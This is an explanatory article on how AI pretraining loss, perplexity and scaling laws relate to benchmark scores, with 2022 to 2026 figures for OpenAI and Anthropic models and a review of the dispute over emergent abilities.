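# Why AI benchmark scores and pretraining loss move at different rates, and what benchmarks can tell us about capability

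## What do pretraining loss and benchmark scores measure?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers track these models' progress with two kinds of measurement. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text when prediction is all it has learned to do. A benchmark score measures how many of a fixed set of tasks the finished model gets right. Models with similar pretraining loss can have very different benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, and o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, had roughly the same pretraining loss. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 on an index that Anthropic, a rival developer, computes from many benchmarks.

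### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, which developers fix before training starts, splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. OpenAI describes a tokenizer of this kind in its gpt-oss documentation, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

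Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next would have had a slightly higher probability. A model can reproduce a passage it has memorised and still predict new text poorly, so developers test it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data.

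The result of that test is the cross-entropy loss. For a held-out text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. Lower is better. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing, a token it thought as likely as not adds 0.69, and a token it had ruled out altogether adds infinity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, draws an odd consequence from that last case: a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss and could still be as capable as one likes.

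Perplexity is e^L, the exponential of the loss, so either can be computed from the other. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity", the name OpenAI used when it published its own figures in November 2026.

For example, a model might give the following invented probabilities to the words in the sentence "We went home early", assuming each word is one token.

| Token | Probability p | −ln p | Bits (−log₂ p) |
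|---|---|---|---|
| We | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| went | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
| home | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
| early | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | 1/256 | 5.545 | 8 |

The loss is 5.545 / 4 = 1.386, and the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. The model's average uncertainty per token was therefore the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o, which is a perplexity of about 2.5.

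That figure is low partly because the test text is computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed sample from its own codebase. OpenAI used its internal code because it knows that code is not in the training data, whereas almost any public text might be. In remarks reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff call this code their best held-out text and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

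### Prediction as compression

The last column of the table counts bits because a predictor is also a compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the same model. The sender gives shorter codes to tokens the model rates as more probable, so that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver runs the model too, gets the same probabilities, decodes the first token, and feeds it back in to decode the second. "We went home early" has 18 characters, so it takes 144 bits to store at eight bits each. With the model, it takes about 8 bits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole message in a real coding scheme.

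A lossless compressor can also be used to make predictions, because compressing a text into k bits in effect assigns that text a probability of 2^−k. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that any predictive model can be turned into a lossless compressor, and vice versa. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can on average use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities.

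*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on the equivalence of prediction and compression. It describes modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. The equivalence is a theorem, but the claim that a better compressor will also be better at mathematics or repairing software is empirical, and only measurements of both compression and task performance can settle how far it holds.

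Compression also shows why one cannot simply set one model's loss beside another's. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "early" into "ear" and "ly", and a model that uses it gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 1/256. The total is still 5.545, but there are now five tokens to divide it by. The loss drops to 1.109 and the perplexity to 3.0, although the model predicts the sentence no better than the first one did. The remedy is to divide by something that the tokenizer cannot change, such as the number of bytes in the raw text:

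bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Both models come out at 8/18, or 0.44 bits per byte.

This problem can arise even within a single company's data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a worry that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look somewhat worse than they are. The size of the effect depends on how differently the two tokenizers split code, and that difference may be very small.

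Loss also depends on the text being predicted, and no formula can correct for that. Code is easier to predict than a novel because it is full of brackets and repeated names. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, according to oaoage. Comparing models across developers requires the same text for every model and a common unit. Ivanov made such a comparison for models whose parameters are public, using three mixtures of text (web pages, code and a miscellany), all more recent than any of the models' training data. After conversion to a unit independent of the tokenizer, the three mixtures ranked the models in much the same way. Rankings from single datasets agreed less well, which is a reason to distrust a loss measured on one narrow sample.

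### Why each tenfold rise in compute removes less loss

Researchers value pretraining loss largely because it changes predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in model size, training data and computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range. A developer could therefore train small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

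Their formula had no floor: with enough scale, the loss would go to zero. Real text is never perfectly predictable, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts how later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

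L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, and should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimate A, B, a, b and E from the data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of a little over three each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier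 team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The formula also shows why progress by scale alone slows down. If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Put these into the two penalty terms and both turn out to shrink at the same rate, so that the whole expression reduces to

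L = E + K/C^g, with g = ab/(a+b)

for some constant K. Each tenfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − E, by the same factor, 10^−g. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a and b come out nearly equal in practice. Let both be 0.3, as a round illustration. Then g is 0.15 and the factor is 0.71. A removable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.71 after the first tenfold rise, to 0.50 after the second and to 0.35 after the third. The first step removes 0.29, the next 0.21 and the third 0.15, though each costs ten times as much as the one before.

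*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls the power law a local empirical model and notes that its slope differs between experimental regimes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) adds that there is no settled explanation of why cross-entropy should follow a power law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that the predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula's constants also depend on the training method and the choice of text. Improving either one changes the constants, and loss can then fall faster than the old curve predicts without any extra compute.

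### Benchmarks and the order of a training run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. The evaluator gives the model each question, compares the letter it picks with the answer key and reports the percentage correct. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the useful part of the scale starts there. Other benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench tasks are real bug reports from open-source software projects, and a task counts as solved if the model's repair passes the project's tests.

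Sampling noise affects every such score. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the score of a model that would solve 67% of all tasks of that kind has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a three-point lead over a rival may be due to chance. The same model can also score differently depending on how many worked examples the evaluator puts in the prompt, how many attempts the model gets, whether it may run code and how long it may think.

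These last choices come at the end of a process that begins with pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. The developer then runs the model inside a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls outside tools and runs it in a loop until the task is done. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness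 lets the model apply it.

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Evaluators usually take benchmark scores from the finished model, with its reasoning time and often its tools. The loss listed for o3, for example, is that of its base model. OpenAI then trained o3 to reason about when and how to use tools, and reported record results for the finished model on SWE-bench and Codeforces programming contests. In 2022, by contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues took Chinchilla's MMLU score from the pretrained model, so its loss and its score described the same model.

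## How differently have loss and benchmark scores moved since 2022?

From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, while the best benchmark scores rose steadily. From September 2024, scores rose about twice as fast as before. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast as it had before. Scores have probably sped up too, but by a factor much closer to two. The evidence on loss is very recent, as OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

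### OpenAI's losses

Developers seldom publish their losses, which give competitors a good idea of how strong their pretraining is. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but published the figures anyway, hoping that developers would agree on shared safety measures, including limits on loss. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

Many of the values come from news summaries. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), in German, gives the value for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the value for GPT-4. The rest of these come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts.

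| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

The models' perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, where a perplexity of 2.7 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. The decline was very uneven. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and then loss barely changed for nearly three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The one clear exception in that period is GPT-4.5, a larger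 model. Mowshowitz dates the new decline from GPT-5.3, early in 2026.

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, plotted each model's loss against its release date. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as steep. OpenAI would need more than six years to get from 0.90 to 0.76 at the first rate, and about eleven months at the second.

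The factor of seven is approximate. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The first line also averages the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long plateau after it. Even the low end is surprising, though, because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a slowdown when compute grows at a steady rate.

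### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. According to 机器之心, the curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and falls to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, are all at 0.279. In 2026, the loss for released models falls from 0.250 (Mythos Preview, April) to 0.237 (Fable 5.2, November), and three unreleased models reach 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

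Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies measured loss on different code, so the levels are not comparable. The yearly falls aren't comparable either, because if every token in Anthropic's sample is easier to predict, an equal improvement in the model will remove less loss. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, but comparing these percentages is also unsafe, because they depend on how much of the loss no model could ever remove, and nobody knows that amount for either sample. The shapes of the curves are still comparable, including when each one bends and how much steeper it gets.

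The loss of Anthropic's models began to fall clearly faster only with the unreleased ones. Among the released models, it fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets (0.018 a year), by 0.029 in the next 14 months to Mythos Preview (0.025 a year), and by 0.013 in the seven months after that to Fable 5.2 (0.022 a year). Among the unreleased models, it fell by 0.013 in the three months from August to November, equivalent to 0.052 a year.

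Three months is a short period from which to estimate a yearly rate. Joining the two series would also exaggerate the bend, because companies have models in-house for some time before releasing them. Anthropic's August model had already nearly matched the loss of Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Switching from released models to unreleased ones in the autumn therefore adds roughly three months of progress to the curve at that point. Techkoll reports that METR takes a consistent view in an update to its analysis, saying that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

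### Scores on a common scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because scores on a hard test may rise from near zero in 2023 to near 100% in 2026. The usual solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks to give each model one number. Epoch AI sets the scale by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 130 and GPT-5's as 150.

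The ECI frontier is the best score that any model had reached by a given date. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the non-reasoning GPT-4.5 scored 138 almost two years later. The reasoning model o3 scored 147 two months after that, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169.

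The 2024 speed-up also appears in measures other than this index, but not for every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration in an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fits best. Models taking that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the general index partly reflects which skills developers chose to train.

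Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which also includes models it has not released. Its values differ from the public ones (Fable 5.2 has 179.4 on the AECI), so a score on one scale can't be subtracted from a score on the other. METR used the AECI when a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

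Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their ceiling. Outsiders cannot settle much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

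Another possibility is that Anthropic's scores made one large jump when the company introduced its bigger Mythos models, and otherwise kept rising at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and preferred a combination of a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep, which also fits the points well. This combination still includes an acceleration, but a smaller one.

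*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still running in 2026, splits the public ECI by company and finds that companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same that year and doubled in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may reflect the same move to large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI made a year earlier. Whatever the cause, the timing fits poorly with the expectation that scores follow loss. OpenAI's scores sped up in the middle of its loss plateau, and Anthropic's sped up in October 2025 without a comparable change in the loss of its released models.

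### Points per 0.01 of loss

We can measure the mismatch by how many ECI points the frontier gained for each 0.01 that OpenAI's loss fell. The yearly rates for the first two periods come from Epoch AI and METR. We calculated the third from the ECI record, which rose from 156.2 when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 to 174 when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is a gain of 17.8 points in 277 days, or 23.4 points a year.

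| Period | ECI points per year | Fall in loss per year | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until September 2024 | 6 | 0.022 | 6 / 2.2 = 2.7 |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 14 | 0.022 | 14 / 2.2 = 6.4 |
| Since February 2026 | 23.4 | 0.156 | 23.4 / 15.6 = 1.5 |

So the same fall in loss came with about four times as many points in 2025 as in 2026. At the 2025 rate, the forecast for 2026 would have been a gain of about 100 points over the year for a 0.156 fall in loss.

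The third row is the weakest because it uses two endpoints and no fitted line. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex (153.7 to 159.7) is alone wide enough to put the yearly gain anywhere between 19 and 27 points. Epoch AI also refits the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, so a score from November may not be quite comparable with one from February. Most of the extra gain came after June, when the frontier was still close to its old line of 14 points a year. It gained 11.5 points in the next five months. This fits METR's view, which Techkoll relays, that the ECI shows no break when the trend in OpenAI's loss changed. METR also sees no break in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses to track skills relevant to AI research.

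The loss figures are also uncertain. If the second slope were four times the first, the low end of METR's range, the last row would be 23.4 / 8.8 = 2.7, the same as the first row. At ten times, it would be 1.1. The first row may also be too high, because Epoch AI fitted its 6 points a year to non-reasoning models, including some released after September 2024. The gain from GPT-4 to the best non-reasoning model of that month was closer to 4 points a year, which gives an exchange rate of about 1.9. The data therefore support a large drop from the second period to the third, but they do not show that the third differs from the first.

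A more basic objection is that the table divides an industry-wide index by one company's losses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set some of the ECI records, but OpenAI's loss curve does not include their pretraining. The calculation can be redone for one company at a time with the values that 机器之心 lists. On the AECI, OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss fell by only 0.002, so an exchange rate for that period has no useful meaning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27.4 points while the loss fell by 0.141, or 1.9 points per 0.01 reduction in loss.

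The earliest step raised scores about as much per unit of loss as the latest. On the public ECI, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 and the first GPT-4 scored 126. That is a gain of about 13 points for a 0.08 drop in loss, or 1.7 points per 0.01, compared with 1.9 for the latest step. The intervals around the two ECI scores are wide and the two steps were measured on different indexes, so the similarity could be luck. But it suggests that the middle period was the unusual one, when OpenAI found a way to raise scores without lowering loss.

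Anthropic's gain in benchmark points per 0.01 drop in loss also fell, but much less than OpenAI's. Measured with Anthropic's own losses and its own index, the AECI, its models gained 29.4 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 while loss fell by 0.029, or 10.1 points per 0.01. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, they gained 9.5 points while loss fell by 0.013, or 7.3 points per 0.01, a decline in the rate of a little over a quarter. Only this decline can be compared with OpenAI's, not the rates themselves, because a 0.01 drop in loss on Anthropic's code represents a different amount of progress from the same drop on OpenAI's.

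METR offered a tentative explanation in a 5 December research note, which received less review than its reports. According to Techkoll, METR proposes that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, that progress in this ability can raise scores without changing loss, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI.

### Is the bend of 2026 real?

The exchange rate means little if the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o came two years too early to cause the bend, but it could make the bend look sharper. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens and that the published figures don't correct for this. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.877 in the old units, so loss would have improved more during the plateau than the figures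 show. Spreading that extra improvement over the years before 2026 would raise the first slope from 0.022 to a little over 0.03 and cut METR's factor of seven to four or five, which would make the bend smaller but not remove it.

A second doubt concerns the test text. OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports both points and calls an artefact possible but unlikely. Random noise is an unlikely cause because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all of the losses together and mostly cancels out when comparing models. The fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 is also larger than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

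A systematic bias would be harder to rule out. If OpenAI had put much more code into its training data from 2026 onwards, or code in a style closer to its own, the loss on this sample would drop faster than the loss on text in general. Ivanov found that single datasets rank models less consistently than broad mixtures do, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on other kinds of text. Anthropic's curve, which comes from a different company's code, also seems to steepen in 2026, but the bend is so faint that it is only weak evidence against such a bias.

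METR dates each model by its release, which can come long after the research that made it possible. Several releases may also share the same pretraining, or nearly the same. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, for example, came out over eleven months and differ in loss by no more than 0.002. The chart can therefore stay flat while OpenAI releases new post-training on top of old pretraining, and it can fall suddenly when several years of work come out at once.

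gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is just what happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and gw takes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the two years before. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for another large run with the repaired methods and the computing power that OpenAI had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

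It is a good hypothesis, and one of METR's remarks supports it. Techkoll reports that, in its update on Anthropic, METR says part of the contrast between the two companies may arise because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A ratio of slopes can be large because the second slope is steep or because the first is nearly zero. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a span that includes both the flat period and the steep drop, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149 in three years and eight months. That is 0.041 a year, about twice METR's first slope and about a quarter of its second. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either slope.

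The two readings lead to different forecasts. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used up its backlog, whereas one that has found a faster way to improve its pretraining should not. The internal model's 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, means that OpenAI had made further progress it had not released in November 2026. But OpenAI has not said when it trained either model, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of improvement from the 0.029 difference.

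## Why can a smooth fall in loss produce a sudden rise in a score?

Even without post-training, a model's benchmark score can stay near zero for most of pretraining and then climb steeply, while its loss keeps falling smoothly. Sometimes this happens because the scoring rule gives no credit until an answer is completely right. In other cases the model learns a skill abruptly, but the skill matters for so little of the text that the average loss hardly changes.

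### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a question has one correct answer, k tokens long, and the evaluator gives a point only for an exact match. The model writes the answer one token at a time, so its chance of getting the whole answer right is the product of its chances on the individual tokens:

P(exact answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token k)

Each p is the probability of the correct token, given the question and the correct tokens before it. If L is the average loss per token of the answer, then the logarithm of the product is −kL, and

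P(exact answer) = e^(−kL)

This holds exactly for any single answer if the evaluator samples each token with the probability the model gives it. The table applies the formula to a ten-token answer whose tokens are all equally hard. The last column shows a partial-credit score, the average share of tokens the model would get right if early mistakes did not affect later tokens.

| Loss per answer token | Exact-match score | Partial-credit score |
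|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 0.20 | 13.5% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 99% |

The two scores make their largest gains at different times. As the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20, partial credit rises by 21 points and exact match by 13. The next fall, from 0.20 to 0.05, is half as large, but exact match rises by 47 points and partial credit by 13. In general, a small fall in loss raises the exact-match score by k times the current score times the size of the fall. A drop of 0.01 therefore adds about 0.07 points at a loss of 0.50 and about 6 points at a loss of 0.05, ninety times as much.

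Longer answers need a lower loss before anything shows. A model reaches an even chance of an exact match when L = 0.69/k, which is 0.69 for a one-token answer, 0.069 for ten tokens and 0.0069 for a hundred. (Long jobs made of many steps follow similar arithmetic, which matters for the economic value of AI agents.)

Small benchmarks make the rise look even more sudden. At a loss of 0.80, a model has a 0.03% chance on each ten-token question, and on a benchmark of 200 questions it will almost certainly score zero. At 0.50 its chance is twenty times better, yet it will still score zero about a quarter of the time, and a chart of the scores would then show no improvement. One remedy is to sample answers until one passes and estimate the chance of success from the number of attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method of this kind, PassUntil,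 which makes a large model's chance of solving a given problem predictable from much smaller models.

Many evaluators have the model output its most probable token every time instead of sampling. Each question then changes from wrong to right when the correct tokens become the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when a continuous underlying score crosses a fixed threshold.

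How sharply the score on a whole benchmark appears to rise depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a loss of 0.05 and half have 0.35. The average loss is 0.20, for which the table gives a score of 13.5%, but the true score is the average of 61% and 3%, or 32%. The score on a varied benchmark therefore starts to rise earlier than the formula suggests, and rises more gradually. But if the questions form an easy group and a hard group, the score may climb, level off and climb again, and the second climb can be mistaken for a new ability.

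Here, L is the loss on the benchmark's answers. Pretraining loss is an average over every kind of text, so the two may not fall together.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "emergent" for these jumps. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models, and it gives dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. On another test, Word in Context, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that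 their architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the redesign they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring could make steady improvement look like a jump. They called this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose among a few options. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their tasks, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still no better than chance. But they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

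Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule can produce a sudden rise. When they applied the exact-match calculation to a loss that falls as a power law in model size, the curves resembled the published jumps. The calculation gives every token the same probability and treats errors as independent, which they acknowledge is false, but the curves keep their shape. They then tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on longer answers jumped. Rescoring the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the correct answer, made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

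The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the examples of emergent abilities. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, over 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. The researchers then deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and rebuild images got steadily more accurate as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

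The image experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because we would also need to know what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. If most do, then most jumps would appear under those rules whatever the cause. The GPT-3 curves also rest on only four model sizes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also leave open which score people should care about. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, so a jump in exact match can be a real jump in usefulness even when the model changed smoothly.

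In reply, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*) plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

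Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, and the threshold stayed in the same place. The measures were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). A lower Brier score is better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also used the Brier score to argue that the jumps were a mirage. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with it on four BIG-Bench tasks, the jumps vanished. Du and colleagues object that a Brier score can improve a great deal before the model knows anything. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth fall from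 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has stopped being confident for no reason. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, though they had to infer how the scores were scaled. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise concludes from this exchange that it matters how a measure relates to guessing as well as whether it is continuous.

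I find this objection convincing for those four tasks, but it does not restore the original picture of a cliff.

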